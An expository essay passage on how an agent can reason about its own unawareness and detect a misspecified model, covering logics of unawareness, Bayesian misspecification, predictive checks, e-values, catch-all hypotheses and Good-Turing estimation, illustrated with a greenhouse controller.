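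*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) gets the same result by using a family of state spaces instead of sentences. The richest space for the greenhouse contains the four states in the table. A poorer one contains only "many fail" and "few fail", another contains only "fungus" and "no fungus", and the poorest contains a single state with no description. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer space, which leaves out whatever the poorer space cannot express. When the true state is s1, the only state the controller considers possible is "many fail", in the space that describes only failures. An agent is aware of an event if the states it considers possible belong to a space that can express the event, so the controller is aware of failures and unaware of fungus.

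In the state "many fail", the claim that there is a fungus is neither true nor false. Heifetz and colleagues therefore define ¬E as the set of states where E can be expressed but is false. All four conditions now hold, with necessitation applied to the union of all the spaces, but the proof no longer ends in a contradiction. K(U(F)) is still empty, but its negation is now only the set of states where fungus can be expressed. Knowing that event is the same as being aware of fungus, so the chain ends in U(F) instead of ∅. The poorer space is also the controller's own model, which it can use without learning about fungus.

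Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, keeps a single set of possible worlds and questions the conditions instead. In his model, an agent at each world has the concepts to think about certain events. If it can think about E, it can think about ¬E, and if it can think about two events, it can think about both holding together. The controller can think about "many fail", "few fail", S and ∅, but not F. It is unaware of fungus in all four states, so U(F) equals S, which it knows. Plausibility, KU-introspection and AU-introspection therefore all fail. This is not a problem if sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same content, as Elliott assumes. The controller then knows S by thinking "many fail or few do", without thinking about fungus.

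The example depends on the controller being unaware of fungus in every possible world, and Elliott doubts that any agent has such a gap, because its concepts could have been different. In another case he offers, an alien tells a man, Iggy, in its own language that Iggy is not aware that skirnobs, a fruit on its planet, are poisonous. Iggy cannot understand this, but he can think "whatever the alien just said is true". He seems to have grasped that he is unaware of something without grasping what it is. But he can also think, in the same way, "the fruit the alien just mentioned is poisonous", in which case he was aware of the proposition. If contents count as the same only when an agent could work out their equivalence without evidence, the case is no longer a counterexample, and Elliott thinks AU-introspection is then defensible.

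KU-introspection is easier to reject for belief than for knowledge, because beliefs can be false. In Elliott's example, philosophers persuade Iggy that nobody is ever "aware of" a proposition, so he believes that he is unaware of something he has thought about for weeks. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) defends single state spaces more generally. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that such spaces can model two of them but may be inadequate for the third. The theorem proves that the four conditions conflict in a single space, but these critics dispute whether every kind of awareness has to meet them.

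### What deduction can reach

Under either repair, an agent cannot acquire a missing concept by deduction alone. Elliott argues that Iggy cannot reach the distinction he lacks by reasoning with the ones he already has. In the model with several spaces, the controller's conclusions all concern "many fail" and "few fail", however long it reasons.

The agent can still combine the concepts it has, as it did at installation when it considered trays on one water line failing together. Many logics of awareness assume that an agent aware of the basic facts is aware of every combination of them. Schipper cautions against taking this assumption for granted, since people often fail to connect their thoughts. An agent could make up for such failures by going through the combinations one at a time, but ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states and 2^1,024 events, a number with 309 digits, so it would have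 to choose which combinations to try.

An agent can also miss a conclusion that it is able to think about. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of two students who must say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned the facts they need, but one cannot answer because she does not think of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Reminding her of the rule would be enough for her to answer. Fagin and Halpern's definition counts her as explicitly knowing the answer even without the reminder, because the answer follows from what she has learned and she is aware of the question. Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that explicit knowledge also requires awareness of the steps that lead to the answer.

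### Knowing that something is missing

Under KU-introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a specific thing, such as fungus, but Schipper notes that it can still be aware that there are things it is unaware of. For example, a family doctor may refer a patient to a specialist because she believes the specialist knows of diseases she has never heard of.

The example is due to Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, who extended Fagin and Halpern's logic to express it. They added quantifiers, the logical symbols for "there is" and "for all". Let A(x) mean that the agent is aware of the statement x, and read ∃x as "there is an x such that". The doctor's position is the first of these formulas, and KU-introspection rules out the second:

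K(∃x ¬A(x))

∃x K(¬A(x))

An agent can know that there is a thing of some kind without there being a particular thing that it knows to be of that kind. In *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, Naumov and Pavlova (2025) illustrate this with a car's autopilot that hears a siren. The autopilot knows that there is a police car behind it, but it may not know which car that is. Their logic deals with awareness of other agents rather than awareness of ideas the agent lacks.

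The first version of Halpern and Rêgo's logic could not represent an agent that is unsure whether it is aware of everything, as Halpern (2009) explains in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*. Every state had the same set of statements, and an agent was aware of the same ones in every state it considered possible, so it was aware of everything either in all of those states or in none of them. Halpern and Rêgo's revision, published in full in 2013, gives each state its own language. The controller can then consider two states possible, one where the language contains only the controller's own vocabulary, so nothing is missing, and one where it contains an extra word that the controller does not have.

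A program could use these logics to reason about its own gaps, but only within limits. Halpern and Rêgo proved that a program could eventually list every valid formula in their original logic, but no program can decide, for every formula, whether it is valid.

An agent might try to get from "I am unaware of something" to a particular gap by naming the missing item. In Elliott's example, Iggy uses "Silly" to name whichever proposition, among those he is unaware of, can be expressed by the shortest English sentence. Iggy then thinks, "I am not aware of Silly." If there is such a proposition, his thought is true, and he needed no evidence for it. But he does not know which proposition "Silly" names, so he has not learned of any particular gap.

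### Whether an agent can know that it knows everything

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The argument rests on a theorem with only two assumptions. One is monotonicity. The other is truth, K(E) ⊆ E, which means that an agent knows only what is the case. Rathke writes Ω for the set of all states and does not assume that the agent always knows Ω. The event ¬K(Ω) stands for her lack of knowledge of some event, and the theorem is that she can never know it:

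K(¬K(Ω)) = ∅

To prove that K(¬K(Ω)) is empty, suppose that it contained some state. By truth, that state would also belong to ¬K(Ω). But ¬K(Ω) is part of Ω, so by monotonicity the state would also belong to K(Ω), which is a contradiction. Rathke concludes that the agent cannot distinguish complete from incomplete knowledge, because K(¬K(Ω)) is empty in both cases.

The proof is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. As Rathke's own analysis implies, an agent that knows any event also knows Ω, by monotonicity, so in the states that make up ¬K(Ω) the agent knows nothing. The theorem shows that an agent that knows nothing cannot know that it knows nothing. The agent that counted trays in the four-state greenhouse satisfies both of Rathke's assumptions and knows Ω in every state. It never knows whether there is a fungus, and it knows that it doesn't know this. So it knows that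 it doesn't know everything, in the ordinary sense of the words.

The other half of the claim, that an agent cannot know that its knowledge is complete, has a similar problem. If K(Ω) = Ω, then K(K(Ω)) is also Ω, so an agent whose knowledge is complete in Rathke's sense always knows that it knows Ω. Rathke's argument compares a model in which ¬K(Ω) is empty with one in which it is not. But whether ¬K(Ω) is empty is a fact about the whole model, not an event that holds in some states and fails in others, so K cannot represent an agent's doubt about it. Representing that doubt requires something like Halpern and Rêgo's approach, in which different states can have different languages.

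A better argument supports part of Rathke's conclusion. Suppose the controllers of two greenhouses are given the same two states, "many fail" and "few fail", but fungus is possible in only one of the greenhouses. Their reasoning will be identical, so neither can establish by reasoning alone that nothing is missing.

An agent can know about gaps it used to have. Let K₀ be its knowledge at an earlier stage and K₁ its knowledge now. Rathke shows that K₁(¬K₀(Ω)) need not be empty. If the agent now learns an event E contained in ¬K₀(Ω), monotonicity gives K₁(E) ⊆ K₁(¬K₀(Ω)). This condition is hard to meet, because the earlier agent must have known nothing at all in any state where E holds. An agent can more easily learn about its past gaps from ordinary records. If the owner installs a fungus module in June, the controller can compare its May and June settings and know for certain that the May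 version had no term for fungus. It cannot tell from the comparison whether the June version is complete.

### Belief from a record of past surprises

Suppose the controller's log shows that people had to add a new cause of failure to its model six times in two years. They added fungus in June, a mite in August and four others later. Each time, the model had seemed complete to the controller until someone changed it. The controller therefore has good reason to believe there is a seventh cause, even if it has no idea what that cause might be.

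The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend this kind of inference. According to Schipper, they hold that agents should generally conclude from their own experience, and from their experience with other agents, that they may be unaware of something. The doctor draws this conclusion from her experience with other agents when specialists keep diagnosing diseases that are new to her.

Such a belief can be justified and still fall short of knowledge. The sixth addition might have been the last cause, in which case the controller's belief is reasonable but false. Rathke's proof does not apply to the belief, because the proof's first step uses truth and beliefs can be false. KU-introspection does not rule it out either, because the belief concerns no particular event. The belief's support comes from the log, so deduction alone could not have produced it. The strength of that support depends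 on how people kept the log and whether the greenhouse still works as it did. If the owner has since replaced the seedlings with cacti, the old surprises are a weaker guide. If nobody recorded the additions, the controller has no surprises to learn from, though it had just as many gaps. The log also does not settle how likely a seventh cause is, and estimating that means assigning a probability to something the agent cannot describe.

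The belief can still change what an agent does. In the share sale described earlier, suppose the owner and the buyer each give the event they know about a probability of one half. The owner, thinking of the lawsuit, values a share at $90, and the buyer, thinking of the innovation, values it at $110. At a price of $100, both want to trade. Schipper reports a proof by the economists Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung that agents do not make speculative trades of this kind if they always consider it possible that they are unaware of something. An owner who has been surprised before may wonder why the buyer is so keen, and keep the shares without ever thinking of the innovation.

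## Noticing a missing hypothesis: leaving room for it and testing against data

The greenhouse controller could not discover by reasoning alone that its model leaves out fungus. The failed trays give it evidence, but it has to do more with that evidence than update its probabilities.

### Why updating raises no alarm

Suppose the controller starts with equal probabilities for its two failure rates. Twelve failures in forty trays then raise the probability of the 10% rate from 0.5 to 0.999. But at that rate, the probability of twelve or more failures is only about 0.0004, or one month in 2,600. Bayes' rule does not use the 0.0004, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. If the data were a million times less likely under both, the posterior would be the same.

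More trays would only make the controller more certain. When the true process lies outside an agent's model, the agent's probability gathers on whichever hypotheses are nearest to the truth as data accumulate. Berk (1966) studied this case in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with being the first to do so.

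The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible observation, take the logarithm of its true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis, and then average these logarithms using the true probabilities. Call this distance D(H), and let D* be the smallest distance of any hypothesis in the model. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that after n observations the posterior is roughly proportional to:

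P(H) × e^(−n(D(H) − D*))

If a fungus makes 30% of trays fail, the distance is 0.15 for the 10% rate and 0.32 for the 5% rate. The difference of 0.17 per tray multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% rate by about 900 for every forty trays. After three months of forty trays each, the odds would be about 700 million to one in favour of the 10% rate, which is only a third of the true rate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for models with infinitely many adjustable quantities, so making a model more flexible does not solve the problem if it still excludes the truth.

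The nearest hypothesis may lead to the wrong action. It makes the controller switch from watering to heating, which is a mistake if warmth helps the fungus spread. Gelman and Shalizi add that the nearest hypothesis may not even give the best predictions.

Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example in which a coin is fair but the model allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to one. A later run of tails can reverse them. The posterior can therefore strongly favour one hypothesis when none is good, and even when the favoured one is no better than its rival.

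### Why a consistent agent expects to be right

An agent might hope to notice its mistake by checking its past forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days he gave a 30% chance of rain. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that any forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, is certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run.

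In Dawid's theorem, a forecaster states a probability each day for an event the next day, using everything he has learned so far. Someone picks test days by any rule that does not depend on how those days turn out. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the gap between his average forecast for the test days and the proportion of events that occur shrinks to zero as the number of test days grows without limit. This is because he expects each forecast error to be zero on average, whatever happened before, so he cannot expect the errors to build up in one direction.

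Suppose that each day a coherent forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. If 80 of 100 maximums exceed the temperatures he named, he has to attribute this to luck and give the next day 50% again, even though his own probabilities gave 80 or more a chance of less than one in a billion. He cannot correct his figure to 80%, because he already took the record into account when he chose 50%, and the correction would give one event two probabilities on the same information.

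Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could be immune to miscalibration, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed that no coherent forecaster can be. For any forecasting method, one can describe a world in which it is miscalibrated, such as one where it rains with probability 80% whenever the method gives rain a 30% chance.

In a published comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but questioned its importance. He wrote that to have the complete set of probabilities the theorem assumes, he would have to anticipate every future discovery and new meteorological theory and decide beforehand how each would change his forecasts, which no person can do. He also asked which finite run of bad forecasts should persuade anyone, since no finite run settles what happens in the limit. Kadane's first point has less force for the controller, because its program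 gives a probability to every possible record of tray counts by leaving out every discovery that might change those probabilities.

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this kind of confidence amounts to arrogance, because it does not depend on how hard the problem is. An agent that tosses a coin repeatedly to learn the coin's bias will almost certainly succeed if it has spread its probability over all the possible biases. Such agents fail much more often on other problems, but they are just as certain that they will succeed.

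In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando explains the argument with infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose the controller writes 1 for a bad month and 0 for a good month, and wants to know whether the bad months will eventually stop for good. No finite record settles this. Belot considers an open-minded agent, meaning one for which more data could always push its probability that the bad months will stop above or below one half. He shows that such an agent fails to converge on the truth for typical sequences, but gives its own failure a probability of zero.

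In Belot's sense, typical sequences are all those outside some small set. A set is small if it can be built by combining a list of nowhere dense sets, and a set of sequences is nowhere dense if, whatever the record so far, some further data would rule it out. For a fair coin, the sequences in which the proportion of heads settles at one half have probability one, yet they form a small set. This is a good reason not to treat Belot's typical failures as likely.

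Others accept the worry and change the theory. *Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) points out that the argument does not work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) replies that the probabilities Elga proposes are deceptive rather than modest. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the problem largely disappears for a large but finite number of observations.

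The greenhouse controller is no less confident than the agents in Belot's problems, even though their models all include the truth and its model does not. Gelman and Shalizi point out that an agent whose model omits the truth still gives probability zero to the data that would keep it from converging on the truth. The agent's expectation of being right is therefore not evidence that its model is complete.

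### Comparing the data with the model's predictions

Dawid advised treating one's probabilities as provisional, as a hospital would treat a program for diagnosing patients. If an event chosen in advance has a probability near zero and then happens, the forecaster should suspect the probabilities and change or replace them. He noted that the statistician George Box had proposed a similar view of science in 1980.

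Box's check uses the probabilities the agent had before the data. With equal weights on the two rates, the controller gave twelve or more failures a probability of about 0.0002. Gelman and Shalizi prefer a posterior predictive check, which works as follows:

1. Update on the data as usual.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its new probability, and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
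3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare some feature of the real data, called the test statistic, with the same feature of the simulated data.

The controller would draw the 10% rate almost every time, and only about 4 simulated months in 10,000 would have twelve failures or more. This is strong evidence against the whole model, and the controller can find it without a rival hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to Newtonian physics around 1900, when physicists could see that something was badly wrong before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

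They also describe a study from their own field of what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. The first model assumed that redrawing shifts the balance between the parties by the same amount everywhere. A graph of the data against the model showed that past bias towards one party predicted later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. The researchers then fitted a new model, in which redrawing mainly reduces bias towards either party. The graph was more useful than a probability alone would have been, because it showed the direction in which the first model was wrong.

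The test statistic determines what a check can find. Suppose the controller could fit any failure rate from 0 to 100%. After twelve failures it would settle on a rate near 30%, about half of its simulated months would have twelve or more failures, and a check of the total would find nothing wrong. But if the forty trays stand in a row and the twelve failures are side by side, a check of their positions would reveal a problem with the model. Only 29 of the 5.6 billion ways to place twelve failures among forty trays put them all together, so if trays fail independently, the chance that twelve failures would all be adjacent is about 5 in a billion, whatever the failure rate.

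Dawid suggests a similar test for a forecaster who assumes that trials are independent. The forecaster's overall forecasts will look calibrated even if the trials depend on one another, so he should check calibration on only the trials that follow a success. In the greenhouse, this means checking how often a tray fails when the one next to it has failed. The designer of such a test has to suspect that neighbouring trays might be related, but does not need to know why.

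### Tests that run month after month

A controller that waters every month and checks for trouble each time has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, then over ten years the chance of at least one is about 70%. Statisticians avoid this by keeping a running score of the evidence from month to month.

The controller can start with a score of 1, double it for every tray that fails and multiply it by 8/9 for every tray that survives. If the true failure rate is 10%, one tray changes the score on average by a factor of

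0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the controller should not expect the score to grow. If the rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.94 and the score tends to shrink. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and has no expected growth or decline if a hypothesis is true is called a test martingale for that hypothesis. An e-value is a more general idea: any score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the model is true. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a test martingale has a chance of at most 1 in 100 of ever reaching 100, however long it runs. The same limit holds for the shrinking score at the 5% rate.

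Twelve failures in forty trays raise the controller's score from 1 to 151 in one month. Eight failures multiply it by only 5.9, and a month like that has a 4% chance even when nothing is wrong. But three such months in a row raise the score to about 200. The running score can therefore detect a moderate problem that no single month would reveal.

The factors 2 and 8/9 come from comparing a 20% failure rate with a 10% rate, so the score works best for problems that raise the failure rate. It would miss failures that cluster without becoming more common. It is also slow to react if trouble starts late. A month with four failures multiplies the score by 0.23, so after a year of such months the score would need five months of twelve failures each to reach 100. Designers can avoid this delay by dividing the initial point among many scores that start in different months and adding the scores up.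 Ville's limit still applies to the sum, but each score starts with less than one point.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches trouble sooner but causes more false alarms. For a monthly check of the total, the controller can work out how often each threshold would mislead it if the failure rate were really 10%:

| Alarm at | False alarms per month | Average time between them | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate rises to 20% |
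|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more failures | 4.2% | 2 years | 56% |
| 10 or more failures | 0.5% | 16 years | 27% |
| 12 or more failures | 0.04% | 220 years | 9% |

The best threshold depends on the costs of inspections and lost trays. Suppose an inspection costs as much as five trays, and a problem that raises the rate to 20% kills four extra trays a month until an alarm brings someone to fix it. The alarm takes 1.8 months on average with a threshold of eight and 11.4 months with a threshold of twelve, so the lower threshold saves about 39 trays per problem. It also causes about one more false alarm every two years, which costs as much as 2.5 trays a year. On these figures, the lower threshold is better if such problems occur more often than about once in 15 years.

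The controller can work out the false-alarm rates from its own model, but not how often problems it has never conceived of will occur or how many trays they would kill. Its owner has to supply or guess those two figures. A false alarm can also do harm beyond the wasted inspection, because it may lead someone to replace a good model with a worse one. Dawid admits that replacing the model is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts.

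With enough data, a sensitive test will reject almost any model. A true rate of 10.5% would eventually lead to a rejection, though it would not change whether the controller should water or heat. For this reason, Gelman and Shalizi advise looking for errors that would undermine the particular conclusions one wants to draw.

### What the alarm leaves open

An alarm is evidence that the model is wrong, but it does not identify the missing hypothesis. A fungus that kills three trays in ten could cause twelve failures, and so could a blocked water line that serves twelve trays. The controller calculates the 0.0004 from the 10% hypothesis alone, so neither cause enters the calculation. A faulty sensor or bad luck could also set off the alarm.

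The positions of the failed trays do not identify the cause either. Failed trays may be side by side because they share a water line or because a fungus spread from one to the next. To tell which, someone has to think of both explanations and find an observation that would differ between them, such as whether the soil in the failed trays is dry.

The greenhouse controller can bring back the water-line model that it dropped to save memory. It will then probably assign that model nearly all the probability, as it did with the 10% rate before, because the model fits the data much better than the old hypotheses. If a fungus is to blame, the controller has replaced one wrong model with another that fits better, and the next check may find nothing wrong, because some wrong models pass every test of this kind.

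### Whether such checks are Bayesian

Some Bayesians reject these checks. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who writes that pure significance tests "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". In his view, someone willing to consider hypotheses outside the model should add them to it and update as usual. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every hypothesis that might be correct, and say that in their own work they always come across some they had not thought of. They describe their approach as non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models.

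A commentator in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) finds it intriguing that Gelman considers his Bayesian philosophy error-statistical. Error statistics is the approach of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who judges a test by its chance of exposing an error if there is one. The commentator notes that Mayo and Shalizi both prefer non-Bayesian methods.

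Part of this disagreement is about names. The result of a posterior predictive check is a probability that the Bayesian model implies. The running score is also the likelihood ratio between a 20% and a 10% failure rate, so a Bayesian who added the 20% rate to the model would calculate the same number. But the decision to abandon a model to which the agent assigned a probability of one lies outside Bayes' rule. A strict Bayesian can avoid that step only by having kept some probability for other hypotheses from the start.

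### Leaving room with a catch-all

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed that scientists leave room for a missing hypothesis by including a catch-all, which keeps them from being certain that their list is complete. The catch-all makes it hard to update on data, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under every hypothesis, and "none of the above" makes no predictions.

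Suppose the controller gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and each of its two failure rates 0.45. Let L be the probability of exactly twelve failures if the catch-all is true. The posterior probability of the catch-all is then:

0.1 × L / (0.1 × L + 0.00013)

If L is 0, the posterior is 0. If the catch-all turns out to mean that failures occur independently at a rate of 30%, the best-fitting constant rate, L is 0.137 and the posterior is 0.99. If it means that exactly twelve failures were certain, L is 1 and the posterior is 0.999. The catch-all's probability given the data can therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 0.999, depending on L, which nobody has stated. Gelman and Shalizi make the same point more generally when they say that a catch-all is more than a small technical correction.

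The odds between the two stated rates remain about 900 to 1 whatever L is, so the controller can still compare the hypotheses it has, but it cannot determine how much to trust the better one.

The designer could choose L by assumption, for example by treating every failure count from 0 to 40 as equally likely under the catch-all. L is then 1/41, and the probability of the catch-all rises from 10% to 95% after twelve failures, or falls to about 2% after four. This is a serviceable alarm that follows Bayes' rule, but the 95% depends on the designer's guess about how unknown causes behave.

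The reserve can also become too small. When scientists think of a new theory, they can take its initial probability out of the reserve, or catch-all. The philosopher John Earman discussed this approach in 1992 and worried that later theories would start with less and less. If each new hypothesis takes half of what remains of a 10% reserve, the sixth starts with 0.16%. It might then need a great deal of evidence to overcome a low starting probability that reflects only the order in which people thought of the hypotheses. An agent could top up the reserve from time to time, but that adjustment doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

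### When the missing hypothesis arrives

Suppose the gardener now tells the controller about fungus. The controller must find some probability for the new hypothesis and decide what to do with the old ones. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that the agent already knew about, P is its probability before the discovery and P⁺ is its probability after it, then:

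P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The new hypothesis may take any share of the probability, but the old hypotheses keep the same ratio to one another. Ordinary updating also preserves the ratio between hypotheses that predict the new evidence equally well. The rule seems reasonable when the discovery is irrelevant to how the old hypotheses compare. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone who thinks new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. Learning that interest rates might rise gives that person no reason to change the ratio.

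The philosopher Anna Mahtani found cases where the rule conflicts with itself. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a live-in landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is either Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you give "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" the same probability. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The rule requires you to keep both the ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" and the ratio of "landlord" to "a tenant". You cannot do both if the other tenant gets any probability, because "a tenant" now covers more than Bob. Another of her cases, about the picture on the tails side of a coin, creates the same conflict when a possibility divides into finer ones. A defender could apply the rule to only one of the two descriptions, but would need a reason to choose it.

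Steele and Stefánsson add cases in which discovering a new hypothesis changes how the old evidence bears on the old hypotheses. Someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another person suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to the two being just warm friends, because the party would explain the visit.

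The greenhouse has the same structure. Suppose the controller treats its two rates as the usual failure rates, without any special problem. The twelve failures favoured 10% over 5% by 900 to 1. Now suppose a fungus has a 10% prior probability of being present and, if present, kills a quarter of the trays that would otherwise survive. With the fungus, the expected failure rate is about 29% if the usual rate is 5% and 33% if it is 10%, so twelve failures fit both about equally well. If the controller redoes the whole calculation with the fungus included, the probabilities of the two usual rates come out at about 51% and 49%. If it follows the rule and keeps the old ratio of 900 to 1, it preserves the mistake that the missing hypothesis caused.

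Steele and Stefánsson reject as ad hoc the defence that "the usual rate is 10%" means something different once the agent knows about fungus, because this defence removes most of the rule's interest. They allow that the rule may hold in the narrower settings for which its defenders designed it. It is safer for an artificial agent to store the original data and the probabilities it had before seeing them, because it cannot redo its reasoning from its latest posterior alone. If the discovery has no bearing on those earlier probabilities, the agent can apply the rule to them and then work through the data again.

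### Planning for a surprise

An agent that expects a surprise can also allow for it in its choices before it happens. In 2017 Karni and Vierø modelled this by adding one extra consequence, "none of the above", to those the agent knows. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø 2022) illustrates the model with a decision about whether to get vaccinated, where the known consequences are being healthy and being sick. Each state pairs each of the two actions with a consequence, so two known consequences give four states, and adding "neither healthy nor sick" gives nine. The agent assigns probabilities to the states and values the unknown consequence the same whichever action leads to it.

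In the greenhouse, suppose that either action has a 2% chance of leading to a surprise, and that the controller values any surprise at 10 trays. The value of watering falls from 37.6 to about 37.0 trays, and that of heating from 37 to about 36.5. The possibility of a surprise can never change which action is better here, because its chance and value are the same for both actions. In this model, surprises affect the choice only if some actions are more likely than others to cause them.

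Vierø thinks agents often expect better surprises from some actions than from others. She suggests one might expect good surprises from using AI in radiology and bad ones from using it in warfare. Medicine has produced good surprises before, as when researchers testing the drug in Viagra for another purpose discovered the side effect that became its main use. Her extended model lets the agent distinguish several unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible". In the vaccination case, one good and one bad unknown give sixteen states. If the controller values a surprise at 0 trays after watering and 35 after heating, watering is worth 36.8 and heating 37.0, so it should heat.

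The extra detail is harder to check because nobody else can verify whether a consequence was the "something terrible" that the agent had in mind. An observer can still verify that the consequence was not on the agent's list and settle a bet about it.

### Estimating the chance of something new

These models still need a probability for the surprise. A method from codebreaking can sometimes supply one. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the greenhouse log contains 500 records of faults, and six kinds of fault appear in it exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next record will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of records:

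6 / 500 = 1.2%

This is because, if we remove any one record from the log, the other 499 include a fault of the same kind unless that record is one of the six. So six of the 500 records would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next record therefore has about a 1.2% chance of showing a new kind of fault, and the chance of at least one new kind in the next hundred records is about 70%.

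The estimate requires no description of the new fault, so it suits an agent that lacks the concept. But it assumes that future records come from the same source as past ones. A new supplier of seedlings or an unusually damp summer could raise the true chance without leaving any sign in the log. Six is a small number, and a similar log could easily have had three or ten such kinds, which would give 0.6% or 2%. The method also doesn't estimate how much damage the new fault would do.

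An agent working alone faces a further difficulty, because someone has to sort the records into kinds. A controller with no concept of fungus might file every fungal failure under "dry soil", so the fungus would never count as new. If it has a single category for all unexplained failures, a second unknown cause will look like a repeat of the first. Dividing faults more finely tends to raise the estimate, because more kinds will appear only once. The 1.2% therefore depends on who sorted the records. Comparing what several reviewers found can give a different kind of estimate.

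In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to argue that unconceived hypotheses are common. One of his examples is heredity in the nineteenth century. Darwin supposed that the parts of a parent's body send particles to the reproductive organs, and that these particles build similar parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not conceive of the possibility that parent and offspring resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. The evidence of the time supported that idea about as well as Darwin's, and later biologists accepted a version of it. Stanford finds the same pattern in other fields and concludes that today's scientists have probably also failed to conceive of serious rivals to their fundamental theories.

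Critics question whether the past is a fair sample. Ludwig Fahrbach argues that about 80% of scientific work dates from after 1950, and that the most successful theories have been stable in that time, so older failures are weak evidence about current theories. Others reply that Stanford's examples concern individuals, and that a large community is less likely to miss an alternative than an individual such as Darwin. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review may make scientists more cautious about radical ideas. Another reply is that much of an old theory often survives in its successor, so the old theory can still be useful even if scientists failed to conceive of the successor.

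The historical record supports leaving some probability for unconceived hypotheses, especially in theories about things nobody can observe directly. We can't get a percentage from it, because historians chose interesting cases and nobody has counted the theories for which no such rival appeared. The record also concerns fundamental theories, whereas the controller needs an estimate of how often seedlings die of something new. A log from similar greenhouses would be better evidence for that, provided the people who kept it could recognise a new disease.

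## Errors that leave no trace in the agent's own data

An agent can detect an error in its model from data only if the data conflict with the model's predictions. But the agent's actions partly determine what data it gets, and a wrong model can lead the agent to take only actions whose results the model predicts correctly. Testing the model against those results will then reveal no error, however long the agent keeps recording them.

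### A ritual that makes the sun rise

Imagine a people who perform a ritual every morning because they believe the sun would not rise without it. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 to them and the ritual costs 1. They expect 9 from a day with the ritual and 0 from a day without it, so they perform it, the sun rises, and they get the 9 they expected. In fact, the sun would rise anyway, and they could have had 10.

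A structural causal model describes beliefs like these exactly. It consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that determines its value. Let R be 1 if the Aitions perform the ritual and 0 if they don't, and let S be 1 if the sun rises. The Aitions' model contains the equation S = R, while the true model contains S = 1. An action sets one variable directly and leaves the other equations as they were:

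| Action | Their model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the ritual | Sunrise, utility 9 | Sunrise, utility 9 |
| Omit the ritual | No sunrise, utility 0 | Sunrise, utility 10 |

Only an omission could distinguish the two models, and the Aitions never omit the ritual.

If the Aitions skipped the ritual, they would see the sun rise anyway, an event to which their model gives a probability of zero. Bayes' rule cannot handle such "inexplicable" evidence, because it would have to divide by zero. A conditional probability system avoids the problem by specifying in advance what the agent would believe after any event, including events it considers impossible. Even if the Aitions would adopt the true model after a sunrise without the ritual, they never do, because they never skip the ritual.

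These agents are in a steady state, a combination of beliefs and an action that meets two conditions. First, the action has the highest value given the beliefs, counting both its immediate utility and whatever the agent expects to learn from it. Second, the observations the action actually produces do not change the probabilities the agent gives to its models. If nothing happens by chance, the agent has finitely many models, and the true one is at least in reserve, its behaviour always ends in a steady state, but the agent may not hold the true model when it gets there.

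### A bounty that exposes the wrong model

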